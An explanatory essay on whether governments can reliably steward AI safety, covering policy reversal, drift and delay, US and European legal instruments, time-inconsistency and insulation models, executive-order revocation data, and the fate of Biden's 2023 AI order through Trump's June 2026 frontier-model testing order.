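# Political volatility and policy reversal as a weakness of government AI stewardship

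## What makes a government a reliable steward of AI safety, and who can undo its rules?

Political volatility is a common objection to relying on governments to manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Unlike companies and charities, governments can require developers to test their systems and report on dangerous capabilities, and can fine those who refuse. But a later government can use the same powers to cancel these requirements. Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe AI less than fifteen months after it was issued, on the first day of his second term. The risks that such measures address, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and systems that escape human control, can arise whichever government is in power.

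In this debate, stewardship means keeping a safety policy in force, funded and up to date for as long as the risk lasts. This takes more than passing a good law. A government is a poor steward if it passes one but then underfunds the agency responsible for it, or leaves the law unchanged after the technology has made it outdated.

Governments can fall short of that standard through policy reversal or policy volatility. Policy reversal is a deliberate decision to cancel a policy or turn it to an opposite purpose, as Trump did with Biden's order. Policy volatility is frequent change, whether between governments or within one. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) gives an example from labour law. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and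 Barack Obama each overturned his predecessor's position within weeks of taking office. Policy can also shift without an election. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models (those at or near the limit of current capability) before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated the order as a sharp change of course within one presidency.

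Policy drift is less visible. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) defines it as a change in a policy's outcomes caused by failing to update its rules as circumstances change. The US federal minimum wage is a standard example because Congress sets it in dollars, so inflation cuts its value every year without a vote. The term also covers rules that lose effect because nobody funds or enforces them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of public records that could confirm implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements, though agencies may have implemented others without publishing proof.

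Finally, delay means that a rule is issued late or takes effect late. Biden's guidance gave federal agencies until December 1, 2024 to make their riskier uses of AI comply or stop them. The Trump administration's replacement moved the deadline to April 2026, according to *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings.

### The volatility objection

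Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. AI safety needs policy that lasts.
2. Elections replace governments every few years.
3. New governments reverse the policies of old ones.
4. So states are unreliable stewards of AI safety.

AI safety would depend less on lasting policy if short-lived measures left durable results. This has happened to a small extent in the United States, where Biden's order was revoked in a day but, as Brookings points out, the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under it. Lasting policy is also no advantage if the policy is bad. Gaikwad and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for firm data may leave people exposed. Some policy changes therefore correct mistakes, and counting reversals alone will make governments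 look worse than they are.

Elections rarely replace a whole government. Voters sometimes re-elect leaders, an opposition may hold one chamber of the legislature, and most civil servants keep their jobs. If safety policy turned out to depend mainly on the people who stay, changes in leadership would matter less. Electoral turnover also cannot be the only source of volatility, because the president who signed the June 2026 order had revoked Biden's order less than a year and a half before.

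The best American evidence that new governments don't always reverse the rules they inherit concerns the government's own use of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, replaced Biden's memo on the subject. The new version kept the chief AI officers, their council and a special process for risky uses, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government*. Brookings traced the core ideas through three administrations, back to an order Trump signed in 2020. Gaikwad and colleagues, however, read the replacement as keeping inventories, human oversight and appeal but dropping the duty to notify people that AI was in use and the right to opt out. The memos show that wholesale reversal is not automatic, but they are weak evidence about how a rule on developers would fare, because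 they bind agencies and not the companies that build frontier models, where far more money is at stake.

The conclusion also does not follow directly from the third step, because a new government may want to reverse a policy but be unable to do so soon, or at all. Whether it can depends largely on the legal form its predecessor chose for the policy.

### The American ladder, from handshake to constitution

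A voluntary agreement is the easiest instrument to undo. In late September 2026, technology executives signed an accord on what Trump had just renamed "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) described the accord as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Unless such a promise is a contract, a company can leave by ceasing to comply, and a government can lose interest just as fast. The June 2026 order is similarly weak because a president can revoke it and a developer can decline its request.

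An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Richards (2021) notes in *Executive Orders* that the Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, though presidents' authority to do so is well accepted. Any later president can revoke one alone and immediately, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2016). Ed Gillespie, an adviser to George W. Bush, described a new order as one "that future presidents have to repeal or live with". An order is also limited in what it can achieve while in force. It cannot draw more money from the Treasury than Congress has voted, which restricts any testing programme that rests on an order alone. In his first week in office, Obama ordered the first step towards closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility, but it was still open in 2024.

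Agency guidance covers memos, policy statements and interpretations that generally lack the force of law. A new president can tell agency heads to withdraw it at once, without consulting the public first. Trump's Office of Management and Budget replaced Biden's memo on federal AI use 73 days after the inauguration. The new memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), cites the AI in Government Act of 2020 as requiring it, so the administration could rewrite the guidance but could not lawfully leave agencies with none. Congress also wrote into law the inventories of AI systems that Trump's 2020 order first required agencies to keep.

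Undoing a formal regulation, which has the force of law, is much slower. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 counts repeal as rulemaking, so a new administration that wants to repeal a final rule has to go through the same steps as for making one, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Presidential Transitions* (2024). The Act normally requires "notice and comment", in which the agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may comment, generally for 30 days or more. After considering the comments, the agency publishes a final rule, which takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 if the rule is "major", broadly one with a large economic effect. At most agencies, White House officials also review significant rules at both the proposed and the final stage. On its first day, however, a new administration can freeze rules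 that its predecessor left unfinished.

Anyone the repeal injures can then sue. The agency must give the court a "reasoned analysis" for the change, address earlier factual findings that contradict it, and consider people who relied on the old rule. An agency usually can't avoid these requirements by postponing a rule, because courts normally treat a suspension as an amendment, subject to the same procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025). The first Trump administration still used suspensions, along with requests that courts pause pending cases, unusually aggressively against Obama's regulations, according to Davis Noll and Revesz in *Presidential Transitions*.

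Estimates of how long rulemaking takes differ widely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), found an average of about four years across 16 rules, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. A Cato Institute analysis of 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014 found a median of 401 days, with 46 per cent taking less than a year. The figures differ partly because Cato counted from a rule's first appearance on the government's published agenda, which can miss earlier work, and partly because very slow rules raise an average more than a median. Cato also argues that rulemaking has too few barriers, while the advocacy group Public Citizen, which complains of delay, calculated 3.8 years for economically significant rules that agencies completed in 2016, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*. A president's priorities also matter a good deal.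 Between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012, the Obama administration finished 61 major rules under its new banking and health laws.

Agencies can skip the comment stage for rules on military or foreign affairs, or when they find "good cause" to consider public comment impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that agencies issued 128 of the 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025 without a prior proposal; 55 of the 128 responded to the COVID-19 pandemic. Courts have typically rejected "good cause" as a reason for a quick repeal. In 2025 Trump nonetheless directed agency heads to use it to repeal regulations that conflict with recent Supreme Court decisions.

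### Two shortcuts through Congress

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress strike down a regulation. After an agency submits a rule, members have 60 working days to introduce a resolution of disapproval. Fast-track procedures, especially in the Senate, make the resolution easier to pass than an ordinary bill. The president must sign it, or Congress must override a veto. A "lookback" provision reopens the window for rules from the last months of the previous administration, which are the rules a new president is most willing to sign resolutions against. The Act also bars courts from reviewing actions under it, as Hart-Curran (2026) notes in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*.

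The Congressional Review Act is distinctive because it also restricts future rules. Once a disapproval of a rule becomes law, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. An AI safety regulation overturned this way would therefore be harder to reinstate than it was to issue. Congress overturned only one rule this way before 2017. By December 11, 2025, presidents had signed 42 disapprovals, 38 of them signed by Trump and 22 in 2025 alone, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025).

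The reach of the Congressional Review Act has also grown. The 60-day review period starts only when an agency submits its action to Congress, and agencies ordinarily do not submit guidance. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that if GAO finds that an old document counts as a rule, the period starts years later. In April 2026 both houses voted to overturn a mining moratorium in Minnesota that was more than three years old. Congress could use the same process to overturn AI guidance that an agency never submitted.

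The other shortcut is for Congress to forbid an agency to spend any of its annual funding on enforcing a particular rule. This deliberately causes drift, because the rule remains law and companies must still obey it, but officials may not act if they don't. The ban expires with the funding period unless Congress specifies otherwise, so its supporters have to get it passed again.

### Statutes, constitutions and the European equivalents

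A president cannot repeal a statute. Congress must pass another, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, and no Congress can stop a later one from repealing its laws. Because the law sets no waiting period, a determined majority could repeal a statute in weeks, though assembling one usually takes far longer. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before the original had taken effect. No AI safety rule has constitutional protection, which is the hardest to remove because an amendment ordinarily needs two-thirds of both houses and then ratification by three-quarters of the states. Ratification took about 100 days for the Twenty-sixth Amendment, on the voting age, and 202 years for the Twenty-seventh, on congressional pay.

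Britain has fewer levels of legal protection against reversal because it has no codified constitution above ordinary law. Ministers can withdraw guidance at will and can usually revoke regulations within weeks or months by laying a new instrument before Parliament. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can repeal an Act within a parliamentary session, since the House of Lords can delay most bills by only about a year. In the European Union, the Commission, the bloc's executive, can revise its own guidelines. Repealing a law such as the AI Act ordinarily requires a Commission proposal and the approval of both the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member governments (55 per cent of the states, with 65 per cent of the population). Changing the treaties requires the agreement of every member state.

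### Rules in years, models in months

Most fields of regulation can tolerate this pace. The federal rule on silica dust took more than 19 years to complete, but it still described the hazard because the dust harms workers' lungs in the same way from one decade to the next. AI developers release new models several times a year, and the new models can differ in kind from the old ones. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. A regulation that took GAO's average of four years would have been less than halfway to completion in that time. A rule that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used to train them could miss a model whose abilities come from computing power used while it answers.

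Slow rulemaking also makes rules easier for the next administration to undo. If an AI regulation took the 3.8 years that Public Citizen calculated, and an administration began work on the day it took office, the final text would appear about ten weeks before the term ended, within the Congressional Review Act's lookback period. At Cato's median of 401 days, the rule would have been in force for well over two years by then, and a hostile successor would have to go back through notice and comment to remove it. A president who wants a regulation to survive therefore has to start early, when there is the least evidence about the newest models.

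A statute is harder for a new president to undo than an executive order, but it is also harder to update when AI models change, because Congress must act to repeal or amend it. Legislators can ease this problem by fixing the basic duty in law and leaving technical thresholds to an agency, which can revise them without a new Act. However, a new administration can then weaken the thresholds by changing the agency's regulations, even if the statute stays the same.

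## Why would an elected government undo its predecessor's safety policy, and how often does it happen?

The legal form of a rule determines how easily a new government can undo it, but not whether the government will want to. Reversal takes staff time and political attention, so most governments keep most of the policies they inherit. A government that does reverse a safety policy may disagree with it. It may also be unwilling to accept burdens now for benefits that arrive after it has left office, or it may want credit for erasing a rival's work. Economists have identified a further reason, time inconsistency, which applies even to a government that agrees with its predecessor about everything.

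### Disagreement, short horizons and rivalry

Some reversals follow directly from the parties' beliefs. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, give the example of the "Mexico City" policy, which denies US foreign aid to organisations that provide abortions. Ronald Reagan introduced it, Bill Clinton reversed it, George W. Bush restored it, Obama reversed it again, Trump expanded it and Biden ended it. Republican and Democratic presidents hold settled and opposite views on abortion, so the policy changes whenever the White House changes party. AI safety rules would be just as unstable if the parties became divided over them in the same way.

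Short political horizons discourage prevention, whichever party introduced it. Testing a model costs money immediately and may delay its release. The benefit is an accident or attack that does not happen, perhaps years later under another government, so nobody can see it. A president who relaxes a testing rule can take credit for the resulting investment before the next election, while a successor may have to deal with the harm. This explains why governments underfund and delay safety policies as well as reverse them. The incentive would be weaker if AI caused serious harm quickly, because a president who had dropped a safeguard might still be in office when the harm occurred.

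Rivalry can make reversal attractive even when it has no practical effect. Alexander Hamilton warned in the Federalist Papers that a successor often treats undoing a predecessor's work as "the best proof he can give of his capacity and desert", a passage quoted in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001). Lowande and Poznansky studied one such case. In 2015 Obama recalled some surplus military equipment from local police forces, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. Trump revoked the order in 2017, which showed his supporters where he stood, but the Defense Department had by then scrapped much of the returned equipment, and the revocation did not lead to a general increase in the weapons in circulation.

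A president's motives for reversing a policy are hard to separate. On January 20, 2025, Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the one on AI, and signed directives on stage at an arena, throwing his pens into the crowd (Rudalevige, *Swept Away*, 2026). He had a personal grievance, because Biden's Justice Department had prosecuted him. But he had also campaigned against many of the policies, and the Republican strategist John Feehery told The Washington Times (2026) that the aim was to change direction after a bad Democratic administration. Motive matters for AI safety because designing a rule better might satisfy a president who objects to its contents, but could do little if he objects to the president who issued it.

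### Promises that stop being worth keeping

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described time inconsistency in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Kydland and Prescott illustrate this with a flood plain. Society is better off if nobody builds there, and nobody would if they believed the government would refuse to pay for dams and levees. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost. People foresee this and build, and the government then pays for the defences.

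The mathematics needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in the first and second periods, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each, and S the welfare that results. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on what they expect π₂ to be. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as given and sets

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government choosing the whole plan at the start would add a further term to the left-hand side:

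(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term is the effect of expected future policy on present behaviour, multiplied by how much that behaviour matters. The two choices are the same only if one of those factors is zero. Otherwise, a government that chooses the best policy at each moment ends up with a worse result than one bound to its original plan.

A government can break its own promises without losing power. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since the government in their model weighs the entire future correctly. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it does not depend on conflict between groups.

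An AI safety rule could fail in the same way. Suppose a government announces that it will block any model that fails a safety test. Developers who believe this will invest in safety early, and few models will fail. But if a company has already spent billions on a model that narrowly fails, blocking it destroys much of that value and cannot change how the company built it. An exemption then looks sensible, but developers who expect one have less reason to invest in safety. A government that expects to test next year's models has some reason to refuse the exemption to protect its reputation, but that reason is weaker for a government about to leave office, so time inconsistency and elections reinforce each other.

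### Building an agency for its enemies to inherit

A government that expects its successor to undo its work can try to prevent this. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that this is why American agencies are often awkwardly designed. The groups that create an agency do not own it, and their opponents may control it after the next election. The creators therefore use their time in power, which Moe called their "moment in the sun", to protect the agency, even if it performs worse as a result.

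The methods de Figueiredo describes include writing detailed procedures into law, hiring professionals who will defend their own autonomy, limiting political oversight, placing the agency in a friendly part of the government and giving the courts a larger role. Moe accepted that the results would "appear strange and incongruous" to anyone judging them by effectiveness. His examples included the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, both created when groups that usually lost to business interests had briefly won. The strategy depends on laws being hard to repeal. Moe and Michael Caldwell thought it would fail in a parliamentary system such as Britain's, where the next majority can repeal the protections along with the policy.

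De Figueiredo objected that Moe treated political uncertainty as if it were the same for everyone. His model has two groups that compete for power repeatedly. A group receives 1 in each period when only its own programme is in place, 0 when only its rival's is, and an amount β, between 0 and 1, when both are. The group in power can remove the rival's programme or leave it alone, and each group retaliates permanently if the other removes its programme. Future payoffs count for a fraction δ of present ones per period. Mutual restraint can then last if

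β ≥ 1 − δ × (the weaker group's chance of winning).

With δ at 0.9 and even odds of winning, β needs to be at least 0.55, so restraint is worthwhile even if sharing is only slightly better than taking turns. If one group wins nine times in ten, β has to reach 0.91, because the dominant group has little reason to fear retaliation. Close elections therefore make restraint easier, contrary to what Moe's account implies.

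De Figueiredo then let each group insulate its programme, making it permanent but less effective. A group that expects to govern one term in ten gains by accepting a programme that is half as effective but permanent, while a group that expects to govern nine terms in ten loses. The published article, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2002), concludes that where many people can block a change in the law, only electorally weak groups will insulate their policies, and that the conditions for doing so are rare.

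On this account, advocates of strict rules for frontier models would probably try to insulate those rules from later governments if they expected to control policy only rarely. Insulation would have a serious drawback for them, since detailed procedures that stop a hostile successor from weakening an AI regulator can also stop a friendly one from updating its tests. The prediction of restraint is harder to reconcile with recent American experience. Presidential elections are close, and a president can revoke an order alone, yet Trump revoked many of Biden's orders. One explanation consistent with the model is that β is low for presidents, who may get little credit from their own supporters for leaving a rival's order in place.

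### The odds of surviving several elections

The risk of reversal accumulates over successive elections. Suppose the government changes hands at an election with probability 0.5, and a new government reverses a given rule with probability 0.4. The risk at each election is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the rule survives each one with probability 0.8 and survives three with probability 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. If a new government reverses the rule with probability 0.9 instead, the risk per election rises to 0.45 and the chance of surviving three falls to 0.55³, or about 17 per cent. In the United States, the third presidential election after a rule is made comes eight to twelve years later.

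These figures include only reversals that follow a change of power, but Colorado replaced its AI Act under the same governor who had signed it. If a re-elected government also had a 5 per cent chance of reversing the rule, the risk of reversal per election would be 22.5 per cent, and the rule's chance of surviving three elections would fall from 51 to about 47 per cent.

The calculation also uses the same probabilities at every election, which is doubtful when the technology is changing quickly. A serious accident could make repeal politically impossible, while a growing industry would have more money to spend on securing repeal. A new type of model might also make a rule so outdated that repealing it would be the right decision.

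The elections are also not necessarily independent. Some rules may be broadly accepted and others bitterly contested, and nobody may know at the start which are which. If a new government would reverse half of the rules with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.7, the average is still 0.4. But 86 per cent of the accepted rules would survive three elections, compared with 27 per cent of the contested ones, so about 57 per cent would survive overall. Surviving a change of government is then evidence that a rule is one of the accepted ones.

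Finally, the arithmetic counts a rule as either fully in force or gone, so it leaves out policy drift. AI rules with fixed technical thresholds are especially prone to drift.

### How often presidents revoke orders

The best data on reversals concern executive orders, which Biden used to make his AI policy. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined revocations between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live, to relate an order's lifespan to its fixed features and to the changing political climate. Her results supported the view that presidents revoke orders when they disagree with the president who signed them. She also argued that orders issued under divided government, when the opposing party controls at least one chamber of Congress, last longer because they tend to be more moderate.

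Lowande and Poznansky corrected her data and extended them to January 2021, covering almost 6,500 orders. Presidents never revoked 74 per cent of the non-ceremonial orders. The average chance of revocation in the next full presidential term was 11 per cent. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued under unified government. The 11 per cent average includes cases where the same party stayed in power, so it should be compared with the 0.2 and 0.45 in the arithmetic above, not the 0.4 and 0.9. An order that faced an 11 per cent risk in each of three terms would have a 70 per cent chance of surviving all three.

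Presidents revoked 30 per cent of orders that set continuing policy, but only 21 per cent of those that directly moved, released or assigned government property or staff, such as orders to sell land. Orders of the second kind were the majority until the early 1950s and have made up about one in five since Reagan. AI orders often mainly tell agencies to write guidance or convene a task force, which puts them in the first group, the one revoked more often.

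Some of the statistical findings are fragile. When Lowande and Poznansky re-ran Thrower's models, they could make most of the political effects positive, negative or insignificant by changing which other variables they included. Disagreement between the two presidents was the most robust predictor. A single 1986 Reagan order accounted for about 23 per cent of all revocations in the original data, and the White House described the orders it cancelled as obsolete or inactive. Counts of formal revocations therefore include a lot of housekeeping, and they miss orders that agencies quietly stop following.

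More recent counts suggest that the historical average understates how often presidents now revoke their predecessors' orders. In their first years, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama revoked nine of Bush's and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's, according to *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents change earlier orders. Each of those predecessors had issued more than 250. Biden then revoked dozens of Trump's orders in 2021. By January 2026, one year into his second term, Trump had revoked 104 of Biden's 162, by The Washington Times's count, which is 64 per cent (the newspaper gives 62). Trump also went back further than Biden, rescinding more than 100 directives that several presidents had issued over six decades, Rudalevige reports.

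If a new government has a 0.64 probability of reversing an order, the risk of reversal is 0.32 per election, and the order has a 31 per cent chance of surviving three elections. This is probably too pessimistic as a general forecast, since the 0.64 comes from one transition between two men who had run against each other. But the next president will inherit many orders that could be revoked. Trump had issued 292 in his second term by October 22, 2026, according to States United's *Executive (Dis)Order*, and the June 2026 order on frontier models is one of them. A Democratic successor who wanted to revoke them could cite Trump's own example.

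### When the parties agree

A new government does not reverse a policy if it wants the same thing. The American parties are closer on AI than on abortion or climate. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In May that year Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The House had passed it by 409 votes to 2. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require federal evaluation of the most advanced AI systems.

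In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote doesn't show that all 99 senators favoured state regulation, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The polling has a similar limit, since voters in both parties can worry about AI but want different policies. People who worry mainly about jobs or children may not mind if a president drops a rule on testing frontier models.

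Events can also lead a government to adopt a policy it had rejected. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that requirement, and his June 2026 order pursued the same aim only through a voluntary request. But two presidents who agreed on very little both concluded that the government should know what these models can do before the public gets them. If that view lasts, a future president is more likely to rewrite a testing policy than to abandon testing, and the probability of reversal would be much lower for the goal of testing than for any particular order.

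## What did revoking the 2023 Biden order on AI change?

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 assigned more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, on subjects from immigration to drug discovery. Most of the tasks concerned the government's own conduct. Only a short part of the order, the part most relevant to catastrophic risk, placed duties on AI developers.

### The duty to report large training runs

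Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence. It applied to companies developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. Until the Commerce Department settled a technical definition, a model counted if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if its data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a fifth of the general threshold.

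These companies had to tell the government what they were training and how they protected the work from theft and sabotage. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report that too. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days, so officials would learn who was able to train a reportable model. But the order gave them no power to block one, even if the company reported alarming test results.

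The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on any activity above the thresholds that they were carrying out or planned for the next six months, and to answer the Bureau's follow-up questions within 30 days. The comment period closed in October 2024, but the Bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump took office. A final rule would have stayed in effect after Trump revoked the order, until his officials repealed it through a new rulemaking or Congress struck it down.

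### From campaign pledge to action plan

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's 2023 order, which they called dangerous and an obstacle to innovation. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which made American "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

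The plan, which the White House published in July 2025, focused mostly on removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. It also recommended that the US testing centre, a unit of the Commerce Department, work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Within about six months of revoking the order, the administration had returned to the idea of testing, but on a voluntary basis.

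### What ended and what lasted

The revocation ended the reporting duty and the instruction that had led to the proposed rule. The underlying power comes from the Defense Production Act, so it remains in place and a later president could try to use it again. Trump also ended the order's work on equity, and on the same day revoked an earlier Biden order that defined algorithmic discrimination for the government.

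Revocation came too late to affect much of the rest of the order. By the order's first anniversary, the Biden White House reported that agencies had completed more than 100 actions, including publishing guidance on the risks of generative AI and a report on models whose weights anyone can download. The revocation did not withdraw these documents, though they remained exposed to policy drift.

The Trump administration brought back some of the order's contents in its own policies. The clearest case is the budget office's memo on government use of AI. Another is the presidential memorandum on AI in national security that Biden's order led to in October 2024. Trump put it under review and issued his own in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump's memorandum directs security agencies to make the most advanced models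 widely available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable.

Other policies never depended on the order. Trump's 2020 order on government AI remained in force throughout Biden's term. In July 2023, before Biden signed his order, leading developers promised him they would red-team their most powerful new models for misuse, societal risks and national security threats. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records that the companies intended these promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Congress has passed no such rules, so the promises arguably still stand, but nobody can enforce them.

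### The two budget-office memos

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Biden's memo, M-24-10, in March 2024 and Trump's replacement, M-25-21, in April 2025. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces both to a decade of work by civil rights groups, academics and officials. That work led to the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House paper with no legal force. Parts of Biden's memo reuse the Blueprint's wording. Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to Biden's memo, so she has an interest in finding that this work had a lasting influence, but the comparison rests on published texts.

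| Provision | Biden memo (M-24-10) | Trump memo (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Statutory definition; no system is too simple to count | Same |
| Uses needing safeguards | Two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact", with largely the same coverage |
| Uses presumed to need them | Include medical devices, police risk assessments, election systems and many uses in education | Medical devices and police risk assessments remain; elections and education do not |
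| Governance | Chief AI officers, boards at larger agencies, a council across agencies | Same |
| Public inventory of AI uses | Yes, with details of risks under the 2024 instructions | Yes; risk details uncertain in 2025 |
| Testing before use, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, appeals | Yes | Yes, in shorter wording |
| Systems that fail the minimum practices | Agency must stop using them | Same |
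| Notice to people whom a decision harms | Yes | No |
| Option to refuse an AI decision | Yes | No |
| Discrimination | Agencies must reduce unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and losses of equity | Agencies must look for effects that may break civil rights law and make "appropriate mitigations" |
| Case for using AI | Agency should show that AI suits the task better than alternatives | Agency compares AI with its existing process |

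The change on discrimination is larger than it appears in the table. In April 2025 Trump declared that the government would no longer recognise "disparate impact", the legal theory that a practice can discriminate through its effects without any intent. Friedler and Selbst note that this theory matters more than intent in cases about algorithms. The new memo covers only unlawful discrimination, so it offered less protection once the administration had narrowed its view of what the law forbids. Some other cuts are harder to interpret. The new memo has about 9,700 words, compared with 14,700 in the old one, and the administration may have dropped some passages only because they repeated others.

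Friedler and Selbst explain the continuity mainly by administrative need. Agencies use AI for tasks ranging from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide, and the 2024 inventory listed more than 2,000 uses. The budget office cannot write a rule for each use, and general principles are too vague to guide an official's daily decisions, so any administration needs guidance that falls between the two. Two Acts of Congress also still required such guidance. Lynne Parker, a senior White House science official when the new memo came out, provided some continuity of staff, having worked on AI policy in Trump's first term and under Biden.

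None of these forces protected the reporting duty, because agencies could do their daily work without it and no statute required it. Once the duty ended, nothing replaced it for over a year.

### A cancelled signing and the June 2026 order

Anthropic's new model, Mythos, changed the politics. Its hacking abilities were so strong that the company limited its release, and the administration began to consider an order on testing (Fortune, 2026). The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing on May 21, 2026, but officials called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had telephoned the president that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop frontier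 models, also reportedly called. Sacks said he worried that voluntary review could become compulsory licensing and hand China the lead.

The draft already contained a clause ruling out compulsory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that the draft had real drawbacks, because participating companies would release their models later than others. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) adds that officials had not settled whether a company could share a model under review with allied governments for their own tests. But Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from Trump's own movement had just urged him to make testing mandatory.

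Trump signed a version twelve days later, on June 2, this time with no ceremony. The draft would have given the government access for up to 90 days, and the final order cut this to 30. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic intelligence, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
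2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it.
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does.

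This is weaker in most respects than the duty Trump revoked. A company can decline, and the tests cover cyberattacks but not biological weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety towards security against outside threats. It also notes that the order provided no new money and did not define its central term.

The June order goes further than Biden's in two ways. Biden's order required companies to report their own test results to officials, while developers that take part in the new scheme give officials the model itself. The new threshold also depends on what a model can do, so it should catch capable models that a threshold based on training compute would miss. But outsiders cannot judge how good the NSA's test is, because it is classified.

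### The demand that Anthropic suspend two models

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump ruled out licensing in his order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on a single company, Anthropic. The department ordered Anthropic by letter to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

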